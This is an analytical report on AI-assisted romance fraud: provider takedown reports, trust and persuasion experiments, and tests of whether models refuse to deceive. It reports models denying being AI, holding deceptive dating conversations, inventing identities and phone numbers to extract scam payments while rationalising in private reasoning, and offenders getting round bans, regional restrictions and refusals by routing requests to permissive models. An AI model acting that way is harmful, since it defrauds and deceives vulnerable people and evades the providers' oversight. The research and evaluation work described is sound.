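OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the Poipet network whose job advertisements and records of workers' debts appeared in the previous section. Some users in the network held long romantic conversations, and others used dating personas to introduce cryptocurrency and gold investments. The network also ran fake gambling sites and impersonated police officers who demanded fines. It may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Its users mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses.

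It is hard even for a provider to measure how much of the activity is romance fraud, because a worker might use the same ChatGPT account to write love letters and forge legal notices.

In *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the scope of the operation impressive. A reader commenting on his post asked how long the network had used ChatGPT and why OpenAI had needed WhatsApp to alert it. OpenAI's account does not cover either point.

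| Case | What the model did | What people did | Reported scale | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodian romance-baiting, OpenAI, February 2025 | Translated chats, wrote comments and some replies | Ran the accounts and conversations | Not given | Not given |
| Telegram bot, Anthropic, August 2025 | Wrote replies and edited images on request | Chose what to send to targets | Over 10,000 monthly users of the bot | Independent researcher |
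| Fake dating agency, OpenAI, February 2026 | Ran the receptionist, drafted and translated messages | Shared the later chat and pressed for payment | Perhaps hundreds of targets at a time | Not given |
| Poipet network, OpenAI, July 2026 | Drafted and translated messages, made images of forged documents | Ran the personas and several kinds of scam | Perhaps hundreds of targets | WhatsApp |
| Dating apps, Anthropic, September 2026 | Held whole conversations | Made video calls, followed users, answered some messages | At least 25,000 users in two weeks | Not given |

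The later cases involve more automation, but five cases are too few to establish a trend, especially since the companies chose which ones to publish. The two most automated operations also brought in customers through apps or advertisements, and it is easier to connect a chatbot to those channels than to a personal WhatsApp account.

### How providers find these accounts

Providers can seldom identify romance fraud from one exchange, because requests to translate an affectionate message or play a character are ordinary. They therefore look for connections between accounts and for patterns over time. Hundreds of accounts might share a network address, payment details or standing instructions. One account might write as a lonely nurse to 40 people and introduce the same investment to each of them in the second week. In the published cases, operators also revealed the fraud by using the same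 accounts to manage staff rotas and discipline and to record victims' payments.

Anthropic mentions one automated tool, Clio, which analyses how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Clio led investigators to a malware developer in 2025, but Anthropic does not say that the tool has found romance fraud. For Gemini, Google says it uses classifiers (programs that sort text by type), builds protections into the model, and disables malicious accounts. Measuring the accuracy of such filters requires tests on conversations whose origin is known.

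AI companies may ban some accounts without ever learning that they were used for fraud. The dating studio bought access through resellers in China, who rotated it among many accounts to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often catch accounts connected to these resellers. Such bans can stop an operation with little effort from the company.

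Outside tips have helped AI companies find these operations. The lead in the Poipet case came from WhatsApp, and the lead on the Telegram bot came from an independent researcher. In another case, scammers sent one of their bulk text messages to an OpenAI investigator. Each company sees a different part of the fraud. WhatsApp can see that a new account is contacting strangers and that some of them block or report it. OpenAI can see someone drafting the messages but often cannot see who receives them. A bank can see the payment but not the conversation.

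This makes sharing information more useful than it would be for a crime on one service. Anthropic told Apple and Google how the studio had evaded their reviews, and told other AI companies how the studio was using their models. In March 2026, Google agreed to share intelligence on scams with companies including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Match Group, which owns several dating apps (Courington, 2026, *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*). Courington does not name Anthropic or Apple. The agreement is too recent, and too little has been published about it, to say whether it has stopped much fraud.

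#### What happens after a ban

OpenAI found that large scam centres typically tried to restart after a disruption and changed some of their behaviour to avoid detection. Operators in Cambodia began telling ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many people regard as a sign of AI writing. When WhatsApp banned one network's investment groups, the operators told their targets that a competitor had reported them falsely.

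The most detailed evidence on how quickly people return after a ban comes from a different kind of misuse. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave biology researchers in restricted countries access to Claude, and its operator was back within days. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a more permissive model. A dating studio using the same kind of reseller could presumably do both. Anthropic says it banned every account it attributed to the studio and worked with other companies to disrupt the studio's use of their models, but it does not say whether the apps stopped working.

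A ban may still be worth the effort if it sets the offenders back more than it burdens the provider. A fraud operation with thousands of conversations in progress would have to replace the model quickly, or its personas might go silent or suddenly write differently. The useful measure would be how many days an operation takes to return to its previous volume, but no provider has published that for romance fraud.

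### What Google and Meta report

Google has published less that is relevant to romance fraud. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) focuses on hacking. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* warns the public about cryptocurrency and mobile scams but does not report who has misused Gemini.

Meta develops AI models, but most of its evidence comes from its social networks, where many of these relationships begin. It removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts associated with scam centres in 2025, according to its *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). Through an information exchange called FIRE, Meta (2026) also took down more than 15,000 accounts and other assets that posed as Japanese women looking for relationships. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a joint operation with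 American and Thai authorities that removed over 1.4 million assets and contributed to 63 arrests.

These numbers are large partly because accounts are easy to create. The same Meta publication describes about 575,000 accounts, most of them dormant, that someone in Pakistan had mass-produced, probably to use once they were old enough to look genuine. Deleting all of them might protect fewer people than deleting one account with 50 conversations in progress. Arrests are better evidence of disruption, but Meta does not say how many of the 63 people ran scams and how many only worked in them.

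Meta writes that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and has seen signs of Southeast Asian scam operations moving to new countries after crackdowns. It tries to detect offenders by their behaviour, such as how accounts connect and coordinate, because this should work however well a model writes.

Meta said in August 2026 that offenders were widely using AI-generated content but that it had not yet seen them use agents extensively at scale. The dating apps are an exception, but they kept their conversations in their own software, where Meta would not have seen them.

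Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, scam groups were also moving away from high-volume romance and cryptocurrency schemes towards more targeted tactics, including picking out wealthy people. This shift is some evidence against the idea that AI, by making conversations easier to run, will simply lead offenders to approach everyone. But models can also make it easier to research a wealthy target, and Meta's own enforcement may have made bulk messaging less profitable.

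### How much the cases can support

Anthropic says that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The dating apps therefore show that a model can hold thousands of deceptive conversations at once, but not how common such operations are. A company could help by publishing how many accounts it bans for romance fraud each quarter and how it defines and finds such accounts. A rise in that number could still reflect better detection rather than more fraud.

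What a company finds also depends on where and how it looks, as Meta cautions about its own observations. Meta examined about a month of prompts that its cyber-misuse classifier had flagged on Meta AI. Nearly 92% involved developing exploits, while social engineering techniques each appeared in fewer than 5%. Meta designed the classifier to detect hacking and phishing, so a request for a warmer reply to a widower would probably not trigger it. The low percentages are therefore not good evidence that scammers rarely use the service.

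OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. This estimate needs similar care because OpenAI can count only the scam use it recognises, and it can easily miss scammers translating small talk. The ratio also doesn't measure how much harm each use prevents or causes. Three checks of suspicious text messages don't offset the loss of one person's pension, although some of those checks may well have prevented a loss of that size.

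The companies know little about victims. OpenAI relies on what scammers type, and scammers may exaggerate to impress a manager or a target. Anthropic counted the dating app's users but does not report their losses, ages or sexes. It also aims to measure how much speed, scale and depth AI adds, but in the dating case it reports only the scale the studio reached with AI. It has no figure for what the studio would have managed with human writers, so the case cannot show how much Claude added.

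Outsiders can check some of this because Anthropic published the apps' brand names and web domains, which a researcher could use to collect user reviews, trace payments or find the gig workers. Only Anthropic holds the records of the message counts and Claude's reasoning. The companies also have mixed interests in publishing dramatic cases, which show that they are vigilant but also that their products were useful to criminals. Anthropic's disclosure that Claude kept up its persona with distressed users is more credible than a boast about removing accounts, because it was embarrassing for the company.

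Providers cannot see what people do with open-weight models, because those run on the offender's own computers or on rented ones. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, a consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a phone-monitoring system that ran on local models. Banning him stopped his development work but left the finished system running. The forum research by Hughes and colleagues suggests that most criminals who adopted AI chose ordinary commercial products, so providers may currently see a good share of the misuse. That could change quickly if bans became a serious nuisance. The dating studio already used models from several companies. If it moved its personas to an open-weight model, detection would depend on app stores, payment companies and users.

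## Experiments on whether a model wins people's trust

Researchers can compare a model with human writers directly by giving people one partner of each kind and seeing how they treat the two. The dating apps offer no such comparison for Claude. Gressel and colleagues ran this kind of experiment for a week, and they believe it was the first study of a covert relationship with a model to last that long. Most other experiments last minutes, but they involve many more people and help show which parts of the week-long result are reliable.

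### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from one university's community and networks for a study of how people form relationships online. Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished, 14 women and eight men from 12 countries. Each of them messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were people. One was a university staff member, and the other was an AI agent that wrote its messages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

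Both partners followed a week-long plan that the researchers based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, though the conversations stayed platonic. The conversations moved from small talk to more personal subjects, and in the middle of the week the agent pretended to be ill to win sympathy. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent waited before replying, wrote informally and got back in touch after long silences, because participants would soon recognize a model that answered instantly in perfect paragraphs.

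Participants then rated both partners on several five-point scales. The model scored higher on all of them, but some of the differences may have been due to chance.

| Scale | What the questions cover | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether the partner would listen and not exploit hurt feelings | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Connection | Feeling positive, connected and less lonely | 0.020 | 0.54 |
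| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises and plans | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Virtual trust | Trusting the partner online and sharing personal details | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.007 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if people trusted both partners equally. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The paper labels its effect sizes r, the usual symbol for a correlation, but the numbers match a different measure, Cohen's d for paired data. A correlation of 0.64 would be very large, while a d of 0.64 is moderate. If the differences in trust follow a bell curve, a d of 0.64 means that about three in four participants trusted the model more and the rest trusted the human more.

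The model's clearest lead was on emotional trust, where two of the three questions are about whether the partner would want to listen. Its lead on reliableness could be due to chance, and reliableness seems closer to what someone needs to believe before investing on a partner's advice. But victims often send money because they feel close to someone, so the result on emotional trust is still relevant to romance fraud.

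### Ten people against four

Ten of the 22 participants installed the app the model recommended, and four installed the one the human recommended. Gressel and colleagues report these figures as 46% and 18% and call the model's rate "significantly higher", but they report no statistical test of the difference in either the preprint or the version published by USENIX, a computing association.

The two percentages are not enough to test whether the partners differed in persuasiveness, because the same people received both requests. McNemar's test, the appropriate one here, uses only the people who complied with one partner and not the other. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have complied with the human as with the model. Working out how many chose each requires the number who installed both apps, which the paper does not give.

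| Installed both apps | Only the model's | Only the human's | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

In the last row, everyone who complied with the human also complied with the model, which leaves six people who complied only with the model. Six coin tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both apps, ten people complied only with the model and four only with the human, and 14 tosses come out at least that unevenly about 18% of the time.

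The difference is significant only if everyone who installed an app at the staff's request also installed one at the model's request. If each person's two decisions were unrelated, about two people would have installed both apps, and the p-value would be 0.11. The real overlap may well be higher, since some people are more willing than others to do favours. The model probably persuaded more people than the staff did, but with 22 participants the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on trust.

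The human and the model also recommended different apps, using different pretexts. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, which some participants may have found more useful. Two days before recommending it, the model's persona had mentioned helping a friend improve the app, so installing it may have felt like a personal favour. Gressel and colleagues could have dealt with both problems by swapping the apps and pretexts for half the participants.

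Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, which could have inflated both rates. Gressel and colleagues say the dropouts left for reasons unrelated to the study, but elsewhere they cite time commitment or interest. Someone who found both partners dull would have been especially likely to leave and unlikely to install anything. If all ten count as refusals, the rates fall to 31% for the model and 13% for the human.

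The request was small. The app came from an official store, and installing it on the last day of a university study may have seemed like part of the task. Gressel and colleagues caution that the 46% does not predict how many people would lose money.

Requiring participants to chat every day also removed one of a scammer's main difficulties, getting a stranger to keep replying. Participants often went beyond the 15 minutes, so they cannot have found the conversations very tedious. But the trial tested the Line, the long trust-building stage, and provides little evidence about the Hook, the stage in which most strangers presumably never answer.

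### Was the model good, or were the staff dull?

The human partners were not professional scammers but staff with six hours of training, who chatted with participants as part of their regular jobs. A chat worker in a compound may have months of practice and faces punishment for poor results, so Gressel and colleagues think the staff probably did worse than real scammers would. That is plausible, but chat workers also handle dozens of conversations at once, and staff with far fewer people to answer could be more attentive. The paper does not give the number of staff involved. If it was small, one or two poor conversationalists could have lowered the human scores considerably.

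Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model and the rest to the human. They may have written to the model more because they liked it, or come to like it because it was there whenever they wrote. Several described it as unusually attentive, and one called talking to it "almost addictive". The reason hardly matters to a scam operation, since a model provides constant availability anyway, but it matters for estimating how much models help scammers, because human scammers can also be available all day. One pair in Carter's collection averaged more than 260 messages a day without any known help from a model.

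In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) largely removed this difference by preparing all the replies in advance. In two experiments, 492 people took part in a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, a method for building a relationship quickly. Some received replies written by people, and others received replies written by a model. In emotionally engaging exchanges, participants felt closer to the model than to the human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the model as human.

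This result supports the trust finding of the seven-day trial with a much larger sample, and suggests that the content of a model's messages can create closeness even when its availability gives it no advantage. The dependence on the label matters less for fraud than for an honest companion app, because offenders always present the persona as human.

A model's manner may affect people's trust more than the fact that it is a model. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into three-person online groups in which some of the teammates were undisclosed AI agents. Participants trusted the agents slightly less than they trusted people, with average ratings of 5.22 for agents and 5.47 for people on a seven-point scale. This appears to contradict the seven-day trial, but about half the agents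 were instructed to disagree with their teammates, and these averaged 4.87. The supportive agents, the kind a scammer would choose, averaged 5.57, about the same as the human teammates.

### Telling a model from a person

At the end of the week, Gressel and colleagues told participants that one of their partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after learning something that one had known it all along. Hindsight bias could have led participants to reinterpret odd moments as signs of a machine, but it cannot by itself explain why they chose correctly. People guessing at random would do this well less than once in 10,000 trials, so the conversations must have contained real clues.

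Some participants had noticed such clues at the time. The model displayed a suspicious amount of knowledge, once failed to recall a participant's name, and introduced itself twice to someone it had already met. Participants accepted its apology for being forgetful. One participant asked whether the partner was using AI and accepted the explanation that he was typing between work projects. The model had instructions to deny being an AI.

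A better explanation is that the researchers had made the question much easier. During the week, participants would have had to suspect, unprompted, that a friendly stranger was software. Afterwards they knew that exactly one of their two partners was software and only had to decide which was more likely.

*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports a similar difference for a very small model with a human persona. After a two-minute chat with the model alone, 18 of 41 people (44%) identified it as a machine. When other participants chatted with the model and a person side by side for five minutes, 22 of 31 (71%) identified the model. This second group also had to pass a short quiz and could earn a bonus for a correct answer, so the side-by-side format may not account for the whole improvement.

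Stronger models can pass a Turing test, in which a judge decides from text alone which of two partners is human. In a study published in May 2026 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, judges took models for human as often as they did real people, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* reports that this held in conversations of five and 15 minutes. GPT-4.5, instructed to play a persona, convinced judges it was human in 73% of games. But Rahimov and colleagues describe a test by Temtsin and colleagues in which judges with no time limit identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. The outcome depends on the model, its instructions and how long the judges take.

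Fluency in a small language no longer seems a reliable sign of a human writer. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish, whose everyday form differs a lot from the written standard. In 36 games, judges questioned the model and a person at the same time. Seventeen judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided.

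The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on style. They took slang and missing commas as signs of a human, but the model produced both. This matters for countries where clumsy writing used to expose foreign scammers. Questions about memories and feelings worked slightly better than chance. However, the researchers counted the model as passing if the judges did not do significantly better than chance, and with only 36 games, judges with some ability to spot the model could easily miss that threshold. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but a typical judge asked only about five questions.

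In the group experiment by Yan and colleagues, participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human teammates. Those who knew more about AI did no better. Participants looked for fast, fluent or scripted replies, which were poor signs of AI. Software could still use the same conversations to distinguish AI from human teammates accurately.

People can also wrongly suspect that a human is an AI. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, promised participants that the study involved no deception, but only 64% of those who chatted with a human adviser believed it. General warnings that anyone online may be a bot could therefore make people doubt real friends without helping them to recognise a model.

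| Experiment | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahimov and colleagues | Two minutes with a small model | 44% identified the model |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Five minutes with the model and a person side by side | 71% identified the model |
| Segersven and Henttonen | About five questions to a model and a person, in Finnish | 47% right, 44% wrong, 8% undecided |
| Yan and colleagues | Group task with undisclosed AI teammates | 32% of AIs and 28% of people labelled as AI |
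| Gressel and colleagues | A week with each partner; asked only afterwards | 91% identified the model |

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could imitate a particular person. The model used ten years of one researcher's private messages to impersonate that researcher to friends and colleagues. When it competed against a human friend who was also impersonating the researcher, it won seven of ten rounds. When it competed against the real researcher, the interrogators chose the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the study shows little either way about how well such imitation works. Most romance scammers have an easier task, because they invent a person and the victim has no one to compare the persona with.

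Nobody tells a victim of romance fraud that one of their contacts is an AI, just as nobody told Gressel's participants until the week was over. Being able to spot a model every time still wouldn't protect a victim from a human scammer, so it is more useful to ask whether the partner is who they claim to be than whether they are a machine.

### Higher trust does not always change behaviour

Maier and colleagues tested whether trust in a model affects what people do with money. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest didn't discuss it. The draw was real, and the researchers promised to split the prize as the winner had chosen.

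Participants rated the model as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). But average donations did not differ significantly between groups. They were £25.80 after advice from the model, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. There was weak to moderate evidence that the groups gave the same amount.

Maier and colleagues did not ask the model to persuade anyone, so this null result does not show that models cannot persuade people to part with money. The model tended to agree with what participants already wanted, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, its average was almost identical to the human advisers' average (£36.70 against £35.90). When asked the same question outside a conversation, the model gave the charity the full £97 in all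 20 attempts.

A scammer's model would have a goal and push towards it. But the experiment shows that a large rise in rated trust can leave behaviour unchanged, which is a good reason not to treat the trust scores from the seven-day trial as a measure of how much more money a model would bring in.

Advisers with a goal had more effect in the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for one answer, right or wrong. In the experiment that compared models with people, participants followed the model 83% of the time and the human 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, but the researchers did not randomly assign it, so it may not have caused that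 success.

Participants became wary of inaccurate models only if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they followed accurate models 67% of the time and inaccurate ones 21%. Without it, a model that was wrong every time persuaded them 48% of the time.

The finding about feedback is relevant to romance-baiting, where the victim gets feedback on the false partner's investment advice from a platform that the offenders control. The displayed gains and the early withdrawal create a false record of good advice, and in these experiments a good record helped models more than it helped people. Nobody has tested whether it would help a model that poses as a person in the same way. The participants also had little reason to resist the advice, since they lost nothing by changing an answer about physics.

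Findings in the wider research are mixed. Jones and colleagues cite studies in which models shifted political opinions as effectively as expert consultants and debaters. Maier and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 experiment by Babin and Chauhan in which people preferred human advice in economic games and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice.

### Phishing emails to older volunteers

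The trial that comes closest to testing likely victims used email. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recruited 108 older people through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails. Each received one to three phishing emails written by AI models, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. With a sample this size, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Of the 268 emails, 12 succeeded, or roughly one in 22.

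Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 as "compromised", but these people only opened a web page, which immediately explained the study. None of them entered a password or sent money. One, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. The volunteers may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the study and received several messages within a few days.

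The trial did not test relationship fraud. People can click because of inattention or curiosity about a free coffee, while a victim of romance fraud makes many decisions over weeks and often discusses doubts with the offender. Heiding and Lermen also argue that models let attackers build trust through long conversations, but their trial did not include any conversations with the volunteers.

Heiding and Lermen's trial included no human-written emails and no younger group for comparison, so the 11% does not show that models write better phishing messages than people do or that older people click more often than younger people.

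An earlier experiment did include human writers. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found that AI-written emails tailored to their recipients got 54% of people to click, the same rate as emails by human experts. The rate was 56% for AI-written emails that a person had checked and edited, and 12% for the control emails.

The model helped there by saving labour, since it matched the experts but did not beat them. The result for edited emails also matters for scam compounds, where workers mostly use ChatGPT to help them write. If it applied to conversation, keeping a person involved would add little. But emails are short, and an experienced scammer might notice a victim's growing doubts that a model would miss.

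The gap between 54% and 12% suggests that tailoring a message can help a lot, whoever writes it. But the comparison is with untailored emails, so it would exaggerate the benefit of using a model to personalise a romance scam. Chat workers already ask about a target's family, job and daily routine, so their messages are personal without automated research. A model might save them time or remember the details better.

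### Vulnerable people and long conversations

None of these experiments tested vulnerable people in long conversations. Heiding and Lermen recruited older people from a computer club, who were not necessarily vulnerable, and sent them only emails. Gressel and colleagues ran long conversations but recruited from a university community and screened volunteers for severe distress. That precaution was sensible, but it would have excluded some of the people a scam could hurt most.

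Gressel and colleagues suggest that a model that can fool digitally literate people may be a greater threat to more vulnerable groups. That is plausible, especially for people with serious memory problems. But studies of victims found that education offers little obvious protection and that most measured traits are poor predictors of who becomes a victim. People who volunteer for a study of online friendship may also be more open to strangers than most. Compliance among isolated or bereaved people could be higher or lower than the trial's 46%, and the trial can't be used to estimate it.

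A better experiment could borrow the lottery design and measure whether people give away money, which is much closer to fraud than installing an app. Researchers would give participants money to keep, have a human or model partner ask for some of it after several weeks, and refund whatever participants gave away. They would have to assign partners at random, use the same request in both groups, and recruit enough people to compare those who were lonely or recently bereaved with those who were not.

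Returning the money would not undo all the harm. After a week of platonic messages, one of Gressel's participants wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." For someone who joined the study because they were lonely, losing that friend could be worse than losing the money. Researchers could avoid the deception by telling participants from the start that their partner might be a model. But Kleinert and colleagues found that the model's advantage depended on people believing it was human, so that study might not measure the effect that matters.

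## Tests of whether models refuse to deceive

The model in the seven-day trial denied being an AI because the researchers had told it to, and scammers can give the same instruction. A model could refuse to lie about being an AI, or refuse to work on a scam at all. Researchers have tested for both kinds of refusal, and the rates ranged from almost zero to nearly 100%, depending on the test.

### Provider rules and disclosure law

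OpenAI and Anthropic ban romance fraud and close the accounts they catch committing it. Gressel and colleagues describe a general expectation that commercial models will disclose that they are AI when asked. Such rules stop a scammer only if the model refuses or the company notices. Providers' built-in safeguards mostly target explicit harms, such as hate speech, severe harassment and encouragement of self-harm, none of which appear in a kind message to a lonely person.

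Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer chatbots, AI companions or AI agents to design them so that people learn, at first contact at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission (2026) explains in non-binding guidelines that a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, though companies need not tell people when it is already obvious. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the EU gave companies with generative systems already on the market extra time, until 2 December 2026, to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

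The duty to disclose falls on whoever offers the finished system under their own name. If the Chinese studio that ran dating apps on Claude had served users in the EU, it would have had to tell them which partners were artificial. Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, so a company that only supplies the model has no clear duty to make the model disclose that it is artificial. The European Commission only encourages such companies to build disclosure into their models.

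Most of the AI use that workers in scam compounds described would also fall outside Article 50. The duty covers direct interaction with an AI, and the guidelines exclude translation tools and text that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main party to the conversation. A chat worker who pastes in a reply from ChatGPT is committing fraud, but Article 50 probably does not require anyone to tell the victim about the AI. Someone already risking prison for fraud is also unlikely to fear a fine for omitting a label. The law should matter more to paid chat sites, which often have a registered company and a bank account to lose.

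California's BOT Act, in force since July 2019, also requires automated accounts to identify themselves. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disclosure By Design* that neither law gives much guidance on how a system should disclose its identity during a live conversation.

### Help with planning a romance scam

The largest test of whether models assist fraudsters comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI risks. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. The romance scenario was the classic form, not romance-baiting.

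Each simulated conversation took the model through six stages of a crime, from planning to reaching more victims, with two requests at each stage. In half the conversations, the simulated user stated the criminal purpose openly. In the rest, the user asked for the same information under a harmless pretext, such as preparing a talk on security. Police and policy experts helped write the requests and the scoring rules. Another model scored all 20,088 responses on two six-point scales, one for whether the offender could use the material and one for whether the response offered more than a web search would.

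On the first scale, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, which means the model refused, did not respond or gave only generic information, so this figure is not a refusal rate. Only 5.6% scored 4 or higher, the level at which material is ready to use. The models gave information more freely, and about a third of responses organised it better than the experts expected a basic search to do, though the researchers did not run any searches for comparison.

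Two of the 14 were open-weight models that someone had retrained to remove their safeguards. These two produced ready-to-use material in 22.5% of responses. They are included in the overall rate of 5.6%, so the rate for the other 12 was slightly lower than that. The most helpful was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. When asked for realistic backstories for dating profiles, one of the retrained models provided usable material but also advised against creating a fake persona.

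Openly criminal requests about romance scams scored an average of 1.46 for usable material and 1.35 for information. Those about identity theft scored 1.17 and 1.25, so models were a little more willing to discuss manipulating people than to explain technical crimes. A harmless pretext raised the identity theft scores to 1.89 and 2.39 but made less difference for romance scams. If the romance score for usable material rose by less than the 0.72 points seen for identity theft, it stayed below about 2.2, close to the level of generic advice.

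These averages probably underestimate how much help a determined offender could get. An offender would choose the most cooperative model, but more than half of the model configurations that Mai and colleagues list were versions of Claude with different reasoning settings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the least usable help of any model when requests had a harmless pretext. The researchers also fixed every request in advance, while a real user could rephrase after a refusal. They tried only simple jailbreaks (instructions meant to get round a model's safeguards), which made no measurable difference. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

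Organised scammers also need the least help with planning, because scam compounds already have playbooks. The study is more informative about beginners working alone, who would have to learn the method.

### A model that takes the money

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), who works at the security company F-Secure, tested whether models would carry out a scam themselves. In this scam, which is common on buy-and-sell sites, the seller offers a free item, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each of ten models from late 2026 played both the seller and the buyer, who had one of four personalities ranging from trusting to guarded. Each model went through 120 conversations, and 737 of the 1,200 simulated buyers (61%) paid in advance.

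| Seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left or nothing settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
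| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GLM was paid by 102 buyers and Opus by 25, but a ranking by refusals would put them close together because neither refused often. Opus usually kept playing the seller but agreed that the buyer would pay nothing until the furniture arrived, so the buyer no longer risked paying a fee and getting nothing. In half of those cases it also said it would only play an honest version of the seller. Muse never refused outright but often stopped selling to warn the buyer. In three conversations it then resumed selling and the buyer paid.

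Refusal rates can overstate safety too. Grok refused every time, almost always in its first message, and addressed its refusals to whoever had set the task. That prevents Grok from being used for the fraud, but a real scammer could give the same instructions to DeepSeek within minutes. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other person's money as well as counting refusals.

#### Did the models know it was a scam?

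In 472 conversations, Squire found signs that the seller had identified a possible scam, usually in the private reasoning a model writes before it replies. The buyer still paid in 133 of them. In one, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement seemed legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". Squire considers this a rationalisation and argues that models assessed their own honesty instead of the buyer's risk.

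The criticism is only partly fair, because Squire's instructions did not state that the furniture was imaginary or that the seller would keep the money, and they specified the seller's delivery area. They also told the seller to discourage collection and get paid in advance, which should have raised suspicion, but some honest sellers charge for delivery. The 61% is therefore better evidence that models will follow suspicious instructions than that they will steal when the instructions make the theft clear.

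Inventing an identity is harder to excuse. The guarded buyers wanted proof that the seller was a real person they could find again, and only 21% of them paid in the conversations where the seller went along with the deception. Kimi gave 16 of these buyers an invented phone number, and all 16 paid. Every number the sellers invented was in a range reserved for fiction, so the models may have treated the exchange as fiction. A real buyer who called the number before paying would have found that it did not work, but the simulated buyers could not make calls.

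#### What carries over to romance fraud

The buyers' behaviour applies least to real people. Squire wrote the buyers to want the furniture and to pay once certain conditions were met, and told them they were in a simulation, so the test can't be used to estimate what share of real people would pay. Because the same model played both seller and buyer, it is also hard to tell whether a result is due to a safe seller or a wary buyer. Squire suggests testing every seller against one fixed buyer to separate the two.

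Most buyers who paid did so by the third turn, while romance fraud can take months. A model that cooperates for three messages might detect the pattern after 3,000, or might be even less likely to break character after so long. Romance fraud also has no close equivalent to payment on delivery. A model could stay in character and decline to ask for money, but the victim would still be attached to someone who did not exist. On the dating apps, continuing the conversation was enough to take users' money.

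### Asking a model whether it is human

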